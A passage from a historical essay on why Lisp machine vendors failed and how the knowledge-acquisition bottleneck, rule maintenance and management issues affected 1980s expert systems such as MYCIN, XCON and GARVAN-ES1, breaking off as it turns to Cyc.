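Symbolics also lost the customers who cared least about price, just as cheaper machines became good enough for everyone else. Graylin and colleagues attribute much of the company's early success to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles from space. Researchers funded by the programme bought Lisp machines to develop expert systems and were not very concerned about cost. Weinreb admires Graylin's paper but thinks the money came mostly from DARPA's research grants instead.

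Between 1986 and 1988, many potential customers wanted only Symbolics' software but could not buy it without the hardware. The company did not switch completely to selling software until 1993. Graylin and colleagues believe an earlier switch could have saved the company.

Lucid's history suggests that selling Lisp for ordinary computers would not have saved the Lisp machine makers. In 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers who were writing a Lisp for such computers, and they later helped found Lucid. The new company raised $15 million and sold its Lisp through Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Silicon Graphics, which made the kinds of computers that were replacing Lisp machines. According to Phillips, its revenue never exceeded $5 million, about a twentieth of what Symbolics took in from products in 1986. The hardware makers lost interest when they saw that the Lisp market was not growing.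 In 1992 Lucid released a programming environment for C and C++, which sold reasonably well but was hard to install and slow to learn. The company ran out of cash and closed around 1994, and most of its creditors received about 20 cents on the dollar.

Lucid did not have Symbolics' programming environment, so this is not an exact test. Lucid's revenue also understates how much Lisp work had moved to ordinary workstations, because customers paid the hardware makers for the computers. But Symbolics had grown to more than 1,000 employees, and it could not have supported nearly that many in a market of Lucid's size.

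Management made things worse. Noftsker wanted to keep building expensive machines for the best Lisp programmers. Brian Sear, whom the board brought in at the end of 1986, wanted to sell the software separately and market to a wider public, as Sun did. Both left in January 1988 after taking their disagreement to the board. By then the company had signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. It spent twice the industry average on research and development, some of it on building its own monitors and laser printers, and its main new products came out one or two years late. When money ran short, the investors cut or delayed some of the cheaper products, including a project to run Lisp programs on Intel's 386 chip.

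These mistakes may explain why Symbolics fell so fast. They cannot explain why all the other makers left the market as well.

LMI had always been much smaller, and had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983, each built by hand. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company that year, then lost patience with LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed its design and started selling a rival machine, the Explorer. LMI's total investment reached $40 million, but it had not made a profit since 1980, and it filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987.

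Texas Instruments could afford to sell its Explorer Lisp machines at a loss. It won an order for 400 from MIT at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match. In 1987 its industrial automation and AI businesses together lost money, but it did not publish a separate figure for AI. Tech Monitor attributed the loss partly to the bankruptcy of a major contract-manufacturing customer, presumably LMI. Texas Instruments dropped the Explorer in early 1991, even though the later models had done well in Acuff's tests.

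Xerox sold low-priced machines, at $9,995 and $15,865. The more expensive model, the 1186, took almost eight times as long as the Symbolics 3645 to run SOAR. Xerox moved the business into a separate company in 1988 and closed it the next year.

Symbolics lasted longest. It put its processor on boards that plugged into Macintoshes and Suns, and for a while it was profitable again. But by 1991 it had shrunk to about a sixth of its former size, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

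### How much this counts against expert systems

The makers of Lisp machines would probably have failed even if expert systems had been everything their supporters hoped for. Customers would still have wanted the cheapest computer that was fast enough, and by 1988 that was usually not a Lisp machine. The makers' failure is therefore weak evidence against expert systems. Sun and the other workstation makers later came under the same pressure from personal computers with Intel chips, and nobody concluded that the engineering software on their workstations didn't work.

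PICON, an expert system that helped control industrial processes, did much better than LMI, the company that created it. The group working on PICON left in the summer of 1986, when LMI was already in serious trouble, and founded Gensym. Gensym went public in 1996, and in 1999 Phillips reported that it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. Weinreb observed in 2007 that rule-based expert systems were still widely used, though often not written in Lisp.

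Symbolics knew that it could not survive by selling only to programmers and needed other companies to sell finished applications that ran on its machines. In Weinreb's account, only ICAD, which sold software for computer-aided design, succeeded at this. Symbolics might have found more such partners if expert systems had been spreading through business as quickly as their promoters expected. But the shortage of partners is weak evidence about demand for expert systems, because software companies had good reason to avoid a product that could run only on expensive special hardware.

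Lucid's failure is harder to blame on hardware, because its product ran on the machines that were displacing Lisp machines. It does show that demand for Lisp was small, but this did not necessarily mean that demand for expert systems was small too. Their builders were already moving to C and other common languages, and the quality of a program's rules does not depend on the language it is written in.

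Gabriel complained that Lisp companies had become scapegoats for the disappointment with expert systems. The promoters of AI had raised hopes about how well the systems would work and how easily customers could deploy them. Lisp and its special machines were to blame for some of the trouble with deployment. Cheaper computers solved much of that trouble, but the systems still lacked any rules that the experts had never stated.

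## Why was expert knowledge so hard to turn into rules?

Getting an expert's knowledge into a program took years, and some of it was never captured. Feigenbaum made "bottleneck" the usual word for this problem in papers from 1977 onwards and in his 1983 book with McCorduck. Members of the DENDRAL team had already described the difficulty in 1970, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN. The first version of DENDRAL contained a Lisp function called WEIGHT that gave 12 as the atomic weight of carbon. It covered only a few common elements, so somebody had to rewrite it whenever the program needed another element or isotope. The team soon moved such facts into tables, where adding one was trivial. But the team still had to work out which facts the program would need, and new test cases kept exposing gaps.

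MYCIN's builders wrote that its separate knowledge base made the work easier still, but "not to the extent we had hoped". Davis pointed out in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that a knowledge base could take several person-years to assemble by hand. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) put the figure for large systems in the tens of person-years. DEC and its partners spent more than 50 person-years turning the first prototype of XCON into a finished product. Some of this time had to come from the experts, who were usually the people their employers could least spare.

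### Writing and testing one rule

The knowledge engineer first had to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions. Experts talking to a novice tend to use words that are too loose for a program, so before writing any rules, the engineer and the expert had to agree on a list of terms and how they were related. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this the hardest part of the job.

In one example from 1974, a user typed a rule into MYCIN for identifying an organism. If the organism was a gram-negative rod, grew without oxygen, came from the blood, and had probably entered the body through the gut, then it was "probably" Bacteroides. MYCIN prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, and the user entered 9. The program then printed the rule as it had stored it, with "gram-negative rod" split into separate conditions for stain and shape, and prompted the user to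 approve it.

The engineer next ran the changed program on a library of old cases, usually overnight, and got a list of every case in which the advice had changed. If any of the changes were for the worse, the engineer took them back to the expert. If not, the expert tried new cases until the program gave a wrong answer. The two then followed the chain of rules back from that answer to find the fault, which was sometimes a missing rule, as in the Pseudomonas case. Once they had dealt with it, they repeated the cycle until the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without a mistake.

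In the early years, the builders spent much of their time on work outside this cycle. Physicians kept suggesting kinds of knowledge that the program could not yet use, so the team had to change the program's code before anyone could enter that knowledge.

### Experts could not state much of what they did

Bobrow and colleagues advised knowledge engineers to watch experts solving problems instead of only asking how they did it. One of their examples was Pride, a system for designing the parts that carry paper through a Xerox copier. Before writing any code, its builders described the design process in more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. They circulated the document among the experts, who corrected errors and omissions. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it to the letter. This revealed knowledge that the experts had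 been using but had not mentioned, even when they checked the text.

Textbooks were not much help. Chemistry books gave examples of how to interpret a mass spectrum, but none explained how to list every molecule that might have produced it. DENDRAL's builders had to work out the mathematics for that themselves.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found similar gaps while trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had taken. Clancey argued that experienced physicians skip the steps between the evidence and the conclusion because those steps are the same in most cases. This saves time at the bedside, but the knowledge engineer learns only the evidence and the conclusion.

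### Rules depended on things nobody had written down

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule did not include the reason, that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can decide that treating a dangerous infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth. MYCIN had only the age limit, so it could not compare the two harms.

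Some rules included conditions for reasons that had nothing to do with medicine. Clancey describes a rule that applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, and put the age condition first only so that the program would not ask about a child's drinking. Anyone who later edited the rule had to guess the reason.

A whole set of rules could also depend on where the expert had worked. The oilfield company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of tilted rock layers around a well. It feared losing the skill of its best interpreter, Al Gilbreath, who was about to retire. Reid Smith, who worked on the system, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that Gilbreath knew the American Gulf Coast best. That knowledge was useful in the Niger Delta, where the geology is similar, but it made no sense in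 the reef formations of western Canada. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the team also learned late in the project that the expert behind its first rules worked very differently from several others in the field.

### Rules affected one another

MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the existing ones. They found that some experts needed to see similar rules first, mainly to decide how strong the new one should be. Experts also sometimes had to understand how the inference engine would use a rule, which the builders had hoped would be unnecessary.

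The 1974 rule about Bacteroides shows why. Its conditions include all three conditions of the simpler rule described earlier, which supports Bacteroides at 0.6. Suppose a knowledge base contains both. Whenever the longer rule applies, the shorter one applies too, and the engine combines them:

0.9 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.96

The physician had already considered the stain, the shape and the lack of oxygen when choosing 0.9, so the engine counts them twice. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the error appears only when both rules are present.

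The number of possible conflicts also grows much faster than the number of rules. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and 500 rules make 124,750. In most pairs the two rules are unrelated, but somebody has to find the pairs where they aren't. EMYCIN compared every new rule with the existing rules on the same subject. It reported direct contradictions and overlaps like the one above, and left the expert to decide what to do about them.

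Other effects were harder to detect. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. A rule about alcoholism had been entered before one about steroids, so the program could ask about drinking first without any medical reason.

### Programs gave no warning of unfamiliar cases

Expert systems were brittle because they could not recognise when a case was outside their knowledge. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, observe that a program may outperform a trainee yet lack the trainee's sense that something is wrong. Their standard example is a program that diagnoses pregnancy in a man because the laboratory results fit and nobody has told it that only women become pregnant. They suspect that this story is apocryphal, but MYCIN did accept amniotic fluid from a male patient when McCarthy tried it.

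Testing a program before its release could not remove this danger. A good score means that mistakes will be rare, but it doesn't show which cases will cause them. There are far too many possible cases to check. One set of thyroid tests from a Sydney institute recorded 32 facts about each patient. Even if each fact had only two possible values, there would be more than four billion combinations, but the institute had collected about 45,000 cases in ten years. Asking experts about the missing combinations doesn't help much, because their answers become speculative when they have never seen such a patient.

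Compton and colleagues tried making the program issue a warning instead. For every path through the rules, it recorded the range of values in earlier cases and asked for a human check when a new case fell outside that range. This ought to catch the pregnant man, since all the earlier patients on that path would have been women. In a first test, the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every case it got wrong, but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. Larger tests on other subjects were less successful, and some errors got through. The method checks each value separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of familiar values, such as a hormone level that is common in old patients and very rare in young ones.

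### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

The Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began using an expert system called GARVAN-ES1 in 1984 to interpret thyroid tests. The system produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, and its maintainers corrected the rules when they found mistakes. By around 1990 it had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and the maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

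A simplified, invented example shows how such rules grow. Suppose a program's first rule is to report an overactive thyroid when a patient's thyroid hormone is high and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is low. The program then misdiagnoses a patient who takes thyroid hormone tablets and whose results really mean that the dose is too high. The engineer adds "and the patient is not taking thyroid hormone" to the first rule, and writes a second rule for patients who are. Next, the program misjudges a patient who takes the tablets after thyroid cancer, when doctors often keep TSH low on purpose. The engineer adds a condition to the second rule and writes a third. After a few years, many of the conditions in a rule serve only to exclude patients covered by other rules, and changing any of them may cause errors in cases the program used to get right.

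Compton and Jansen concluded from GARVAN-ES1 that experts never report how they reach a decision, but instead justify it in a way that depends on the situation in which they are asked. An expert looking at the first thyroid patient would say "high hormone and low TSH", which is a good reason for that patient but causes problems when an engineer treats it as a general rule.

The remedy, as Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, describe it, was to use each piece of knowledge only in the context in which the expert gave it. In a ripple-down system, people do not edit old rules. They attach exceptions to them:

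- If thyroid hormone is high and TSH is low, report an overactive thyroid.
  - Except if the patient takes thyroid hormone: report that the dose may be too high.
    - Except if the patient has had thyroid cancer: report that a low TSH may be intended.

The program checks a patient's results against the rules, starting at the top and working down through any exceptions that apply, and the last rule that fits supplies the report. It stores each rule with the case that led to it. When a report is wrong, the program shows the expert how the new patient differs from the patient whose case led to the rule it used. The expert picks the differences that matter, and these become the conditions of a new exception. In the example, an expert comparing the cancer patient with the earlier patient on tablets would pick out the cancer.

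The new exception can affect only patients who reach that point in the chain, so the rest of the knowledge base stays as it was. The method also prevents the exception from changing the conclusion for the stored case. The exception might still change the conclusions for other earlier patients who took the same path, because the program did not keep their cases.

Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 this way produced about 550 simpler rules, and people could add ten an hour instead of two a day. Specialists then built PEIRS, a large system for interpreting pathology reports, without a knowledge engineer and while the laboratory was already using it. The University of New South Wales page *Ripple Down Rules* describes a later laboratory whose pathologists wrote more than 16,000 rules as a minor addition to their normal work.

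This is the best evidence that the method itself partly caused the bottleneck. Experts can explain why one patient differs from another more quickly and reliably than they can state a rule that covers everybody. But laboratory reports suit the technique unusually well, because every case arrives as a fixed set of values and a specialist can check the comments during ordinary work. In configuration, by contrast, each part of the answer may depend on the others, and UNSW lists configuration among its research demonstrations, not its commercial products. Pathologists also still had to write all 16,000 rules themselves, for one kind of report.

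### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, did not think better ways of questioning experts could solve the problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that experts do not normally follow rules at all. They described five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver changes gear at whatever speed the instructor recommends. With practice, the driver begins to notice things the instructor never put into words, such as how the engine sounds. An expert driver simply sees what to do, because the situation resembles many earlier ones. If a knowledge engineer asks for rules, the expert has to fall back on the ones beginners learn. A program made from those rules should therefore become competent, the third of the five stages, but never expert.

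The brothers supported this with an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves without consciously analysing them. But the experiment involved only one player, and it does not rule out that he was applying rules unconsciously. Either view could explain why physicians struggled to justify their rules to Clancey. They may never have reasoned through the missing steps, or they may have learned them long ago and stopped needing them.

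Builders of expert systems could answer that a program does not have to think like an expert to perform like one. Bobrow and colleagues found it more productive to ask how well a program did on a particular set of tasks than to argue about what counts as "expert". A later example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gaines (2000) notes in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that it won by searching through moves on special hardware, which tells us little about how people play. Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can match human intuition by other means, but it does little to support expert systems because its strength came mainly from search.

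MYCIN is a better test, since its rules did come from experts. In the meningitis trial it scored at least as well as Stanford's specialists, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a program can never be more than competent. But MYCIN worked from written summaries of the patients, and people had already decided which facts to include, which is part of a physician's skill. The brothers' argument therefore seems too strong for narrow tasks in which the relevant facts are given, but it is much more convincing for work in which someone first has to notice what is relevant.

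### Attempts to speed up the work

Researchers tried to help the expert with programs as well as with better interviews. TEIRESIAS, the program Davis wrote to help physicians correct MYCIN, looked for patterns in the existing rules and used them to suggest what a new rule might be missing and where the knowledge base was incomplete. It also had the physician make corrections while working on a particular patient, which helped focus attention on the fault. MYCIN's builders considered the experiment highly successful, and much of the program ended up in EMYCIN. But the infectious-disease specialists they worked with never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

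TEIRESIAS could help only after the engineer and the expert had agreed on the basic concepts. A later program, ROGET, was meant for that earlier stage. It prompted the expert for the new system's goal, the available evidence and how the evidence led to the goal. ROGET contained no knowledge of the new subject, but it did encode some of what knowledge engineers know about how such systems are usually organised. For example, it could distinguish between "hard" evidence from laboratory instruments and "soft" evidence based on what people reported.

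Others borrowed interview techniques from psychology. In one, the repertory grid, the interviewer names three diseases and asks the expert how two of them are alike and different from the third. If the expert says that two come on suddenly, the interviewer has found a scale from sudden to gradual, and can ask the expert to place the other diseases on it. The expert never has to state a rule, and may reveal distinctions that would not have come up in conversation. John Boose wrote a program based on the same branch of psychology. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the available techniques, concluded that each had some value but none was best for every purpose. It also found that builders tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' accounts of how they solved problems.

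Tom Gruber's doctoral research, published in 1989, took an approach closer to Compton's. Gruber's program followed an expert's work on a case and then asked for the reasons behind each decision. In one experiment, it questioned a heart surgeon about treating a patient. According to *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on Gruber's website, the program needed a good deal of knowledge about diagnosis before it could ask these questions. Somebody had to supply that knowledge first, so the tool reduced the bottleneck without removing it.

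In 1986 Boose and Brian Gaines started a series of workshops on knowledge acquisition. They had planned the first for about 40 specialists, but received some 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000 there had been 30 meetings in North America, Europe and Asia, with over 1,000 papers. Gaines thought "false euphoria" was too simple an explanation for the excitement of the 1980s, though he acknowledged that it might seem reasonable. Expert systems were still useful in some companies, and ordinary business software had taken over many of the field's ideas, including ways for managers to write rules without a programmer. Other technologies had also met some of the same needs. Companies short of experts could train more people online, and the web had made it easier to find and ask a human expert.

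These are real achievements, but none of them shows that getting a large body of knowledge out of an expert had become cheap. On his website, Gruber still calls the bottleneck the main reason that expert systems did not become ubiquitous. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, says it pushed researchers towards programs that learn from data. If they are right, expert systems should have suffered most in fields where the knowledge kept changing, because companies there had to keep paying for new rules for as long as they used the system.

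## Did the systems in use fail because of the knowledge problem?

Most early commercial expert systems went out of use within a few years, usually for reasons other than bad advice. Even so, accounts of the period tend to blame the difficulty of turning expert knowledge into rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) names the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck as the limit on expert systems. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further, arguing that if-then rules could hold only the shallowest layer of what experts know. Either claim could explain why companies never built many of the systems they wanted. But companies also gave up systems that worked, and DEC kept using one whose knowledge changed faster than almost any other's.

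### How XCON grew

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Orders often left out a necessary part or combined parts that would not work together. In each assembly plant, employees called technical editors worked out how the parts should fit together and drew diagrams for the technicians. John McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that DEC had tried several times to write a program for this job and failed each time.

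McDermott started work on a rule-based program, R1, at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. DEC, which later renamed it XCON, would not pay for the program until it had seen a prototype. The prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months to build. One rule dealt with a circuit board for connecting terminals. If a cabinet had enough free slots of the right type for the board, the program then checked whether there was also panel space.

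McDermott guessed from the prototype's mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have a third. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules, because unusual orders required twice as many rules as the basic task. DEC then had six experts check the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not normally work out.

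The program did much worse in daily use. Between May and December 1980, the plants sent in problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott attributed about three-fifths of the reports to faults in the rules or in the program's descriptions of components, and the rest to typing errors in the orders or confusion among the staff. Roughly 24 percent of orders therefore exposed a fault, although people at DEC had expected the program to get at least 90 percent right. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers might ask for.

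| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's test |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a new version of its language |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use in all DEC's American assembly plants |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC takes over the upkeep |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configures every VAX-11 made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

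The usual figure of 480 rules for the first release presumably refers to the rewritten version of 1980.

Missing expert knowledge accounts for only part of this growth. The program gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, and only about 100 of them filled gaps that problem reports had exposed. The other 250 gave it new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. One of the main reasons for building the program was to have it automatically add any parts missing from an order, so McDermott was shocked when a plant manager complained that this made it less useful. When an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. The problem arose because the builders hadn't known how the plant handled its orders, not because the experts had held anything back about configuring computers.

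XCON eventually paid off. Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* that DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

### What it cost to keep the rules up to date

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Some changes were probably small, but each might affect other rules, and 6,200 rules make more than 19 million pairs.

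DEC started with 12 people looking after the program in 1980. By 1989, Haigh writes, it had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software of all its internal expert systems. The $40 million in savings comes to about $680,000 per person, far more than a programmer cost at the time. DEC had some reason to overstate the savings, since it also sold computers for AI work. But even if the true figure was half as large, XCON was worth its upkeep. Most companies had no single task on which a program could save so much, and Haigh argues that few could have afforded a staff like DEC's.

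Stephen Polit of DEC wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the people DEC first assigned to XCON were engineers with no background in AI, and none of them knew the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. When DEC acquired XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople choose components, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train another group. It then set up a formal training programme that took about a year, with 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

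Experts' difficulty in explaining what they knew contributed little to these costs. McDermott learned much of the task from two configuration manuals and from an engineer who had already broken it into steps. Experts left things out, and they noticed many of the gaps only when they saw the program make a mistake. But even a perfect set of rules would soon have been out of date, because DEC kept changing its products.

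Other systems had the same trouble with knowledge that was already written down. MATIAS, a program for a Finnish bank, analysed farm loan applications using a few thousand if-then rules. Most of its knowledge came from documents about loan policies and regulations, but Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003) recall in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* that its builders still had difficulty checking and maintaining the rules. Legal expert systems also had to keep up with laws that legislatures amend and repeal at unpredictable times. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) say in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that this problem had limited the systems' practical use.

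### RIME and a different way of writing the knowledge

Some of XCON's upkeep came from how its developers had written the rules. At each step, its language, OPS, found every rule whose conditions were met and applied one, generally the most specific. In principle, people could add rules without deciding when each one should run.

A reader's comment on Software Memories, by someone who recalls helping to transfer XCON to DEC, describes a system that was messier in practice. New rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and finding out why took hours, so the builders added a counter to force rules to run in a fixed order. The commenter also recalls that ordinary Lisp code handled some of the hardest work. A blog comment is weak evidence, but McDermott's account supports the claim about Lisp. The first version used Lisp routines for two parts of the task because the experts had sworn,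 wrongly, that they had explained everything about those parts.

McDermott's team found how tangled the rules had become when it rewrote the program in 1980. Translating it directly into the new version of OPS would have taken a few weeks, but the team also reorganised the knowledge, which took about four person-months. It eliminated some 150 rules by removing repetition, simplifying the program's methods and replacing groups of special cases with general rules. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge a piece at a time tends to produce a convoluted knowledge base, and expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

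DEC developed RIME, a new rule-based language, for XCON's successor, mainly to make the rules easier to maintain. By then no one person could keep track of all the product knowledge in the program, so the company also worked out ways to divide the rules into modules that different maintainers could specialise in. Soloway and colleagues evaluated the new design in 1987. They found the old XCON's performance satisfactory but said the program was getting harder to change. DEC was still writing the RIME version, so they could assess only its potential to make maintenance easier, not how much work it saved over several years.

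AT&T later tried to do without most of the rules in PROSE, a system that configured telephone equipment. Some of the products changed almost as fast as DEC's. According to Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, PROSE's knowledge base consisted mainly of product descriptions. For example, two kinds of circuit card shared the seven slots on a certain shelf, so the shelf could hold at most seven of these cards in total. That limit applies at any stage of an order, so the person who wrote it did not have to think about when the program would use it. The software also checked new descriptions against existing ones and reported contradictions. Before PROSE, one product's specifications generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. PROSE could send a valid order immediately.

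Wright and colleagues were describing their own system fairly early in its life, but they give good reason to think that if-then rules made upkeep harder than it had to be. They also found that better notation did not remove the work, because someone still had to describe each new product before the configurator was of much use for it. The knowledge engineers couldn't control when the changes came.

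### Gill's survey

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the broadest evidence about systems in use. Gill selected an important group of systems built in the early and mid-1980s from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced them through a telephone survey and collected detailed information on each. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third continued to thrive.

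Gill used statistical analysis and people's accounts of what had happened to study why so many systems were short-lived. The most important causes appeared to be managerial, and Gill concluded that failure to meet technical or economic goals was not the explanation. In some cases users did not accept the system, or the company could not keep the people who had developed it. Other companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or their priorities changed.

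This is strong evidence against the idea that the systems mostly failed because their rules could not match an expert's judgment. But the catalogue included only systems that had progressed far enough for their owners to publicise them. Most projects that stalled because nobody could write the rules would have been missing, so we can learn little from the survey about how often that happened. People may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a colleague left than that their system never worked very well. And because companies replace ordinary software too, the loss of about two-thirds of the systems in five years would be weaker evidence of a problem specific to expert systems if other new business programs of the time had done nearly as poorly.

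Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, looked more closely at the users, again with systems from the early and mid-1980s. Research on job design suggests that people are more motivated when they have control over their work and it isn't routine. Gill found that changes in users' tasks were significantly related to whether they kept using an expert system, in the direction this research predicts. A system could therefore give good answers and still lose its users because it made their jobs duller, a problem that better rules would not have fixed.

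At Mary Kay Cosmetics, an expert system significantly changed how people worked. The company wanted a program to choose packaging and set prices for its products, partly out of curiosity about expert systems and partly to reduce mistakes. The packaging had to suit both the marketing plan and the chemistry of the product. If Gill is right, the future of a program like this depended on whether its users liked their changed jobs as well as on the quality of its advice.

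Nurminen and colleagues looked back at eight expert systems that Nokia's research centre developed between 1986 and 1990. They had worked on the systems and chose the most influential and widely used ones, so these eight probably did better than average. Up to five were still in use in some form by 2002. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, handled several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it around 1997 as fixed exchanges became a less important business, not because of its rules.

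Two of the other Nokia systems did run into the knowledge problem. RFT was meant to give less experienced engineers the design rules of senior ones. A prototype was fairly easy to make, but updating the rules was extremely difficult, and only the program's graphical interface lasted. CabCon designed cables, but customers needed so many kinds that its rules often could not produce a satisfactory design. Correcting the design by hand was clumsy, and the program never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use.

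### Comparing the explanations

If the cost of knowledge was decisive, companies should have given up systems whose rules changed often, unless the savings were very large. XCON fits this well, because DEC's savings were much larger than the cost of making thousands of changes a year. The slow adoption of legal systems fits too. Gill's results are harder to explain this way, since the systems that companies dropped had generally met their economic goals. But a system can be profitable at first and become a burden a few years later. Millett and Powell, as summarised by Nurminen and colleagues, listed a lack of resources for maintenance among the main causes of failure.

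If bad management was the main cause, companies should have abandoned systems that still gave good advice, in stable fields as well as changing ones. Gill found roughly this. Nurminen and colleagues, however, cite a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont in which support from managers made no measurable difference to success. Most of those systems were very small and had a single developer, so they may not have needed much support. A bigger difficulty is that the same companies kept their databases running, so bad management can be the main explanation only if expert systems needed more from managers than other software did.

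Overselling did harm. Bobrow and colleagues warned of unrealistic expectations in 1986, and XCON might not have survived its first year if DEC's managers had expected a finished product. McDermott gives much of the credit for its survival to three people at DEC who worked hard to keep expectations down. Few others were closely involved at first, and most of them were willing to overlook XCON's mistakes. But overselling explains the vendors' troubles better than it explains the end of a program that people had used for years, because by then its users knew what it could do. Overselling also cannot explain why useful systems did not regain support after the publicity died down.

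If the main problem was poor fit with company computing, systems built into other software should have lasted longer than separate ones. Nokia's experience partly supports this. RFT never spread widely, partly because its dependence on Lisp tied it to an expensive workstation, and several of the survivors moved to C or C++ and ordinary computers. But seven of the eight systems were part of larger programs, and the exception, MATIAS, had stayed in use at the bank for years, so these cases can't show that separate systems did worse. Poor fit also cannot have been the whole problem, because vendors that switched to common languages and mainframes still failed to build a lasting market.

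*Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) recommended choosing experts more carefully, shaping users' expectations, understanding how a system would affect their jobs, and matching the tools to the problem. This advice touched on all four explanations.

The most convincing explanation involves both upkeep and management. An expert system needed trained people to maintain it for as long as its field kept changing, so a company could lose it unusually easily. A reorganisation or a new manager with other priorities could end the upkeep, and the program would soon be out of date even though its original rules had been good.

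### When the developers left

Gill identified the loss of developers as one of the main causes, and in many cases it was probably the knowledge problem in another form. The rules recorded what a program should do but often not why, as with the age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism. The person who wrote such a rule could change it safely, but a successor might have to go back to the expert, who might never have known about the condition.

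People who inherited other systems had similar difficulties. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe a rule-based program that turned astronomers' proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope into the details needed for scheduling. When its original developer was no longer responsible for running it, the new maintainers found it very hard to predict the side effects of adding a rule. The developer had evidently known things about the rules that were not written in them. A company that built an expert system to depend less on a scarce specialist could end up depending on a scarce knowledge engineer as well.

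This could make a knowledge problem look like a management problem. Suppose a program saves a company $200,000 a year and needs one maintainer, who costs $80,000. The maintainer leaves. A replacement needs a year of training, as DEC's did, and during that year the rules fall behind the company's products. Users stop trusting the advice, and the manager decides not to hire anyone. In a survey, this system would count as one that met its technical and economic goals but whose owner could not retain its developer.

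Not all of this was peculiar to expert systems, since ordinary programs also suffer when their programmers leave. Developers were also hard to keep because AI specialists were scarce in the 1980s and other companies offered them high wages. But better ways of recording knowledge made the work easier to hand over. At AT&T, product experts could understand PROSE's descriptions with a little help, and in Sydney, specialists maintained ripple-down rules without a knowledge engineer. Changing how people recorded knowledge would not have helped so much if wages had been the only problem.

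The trouble companies had in moving from development to maintenance probably had much the same origin, but Gill's other two causes mostly did not. Nokia would have stopped using DXCON no matter how easy its rules were to change, and a program that made people's work duller would have lost users even if it had never needed another rule.

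## Would far more hand-entered knowledge have been enough?

Better ways of writing rules made expert systems easier to maintain, but they didn't give a program any knowledge outside its own field. Doug Lenat thought the remedy was to write down far more knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. By the early 2020s its knowledge base held about 30 million statements, compared with XCON's 6,200 rules in 1987. Cyc is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether expert systems simply had too little knowledge.

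### Why Lenat expected a threshold

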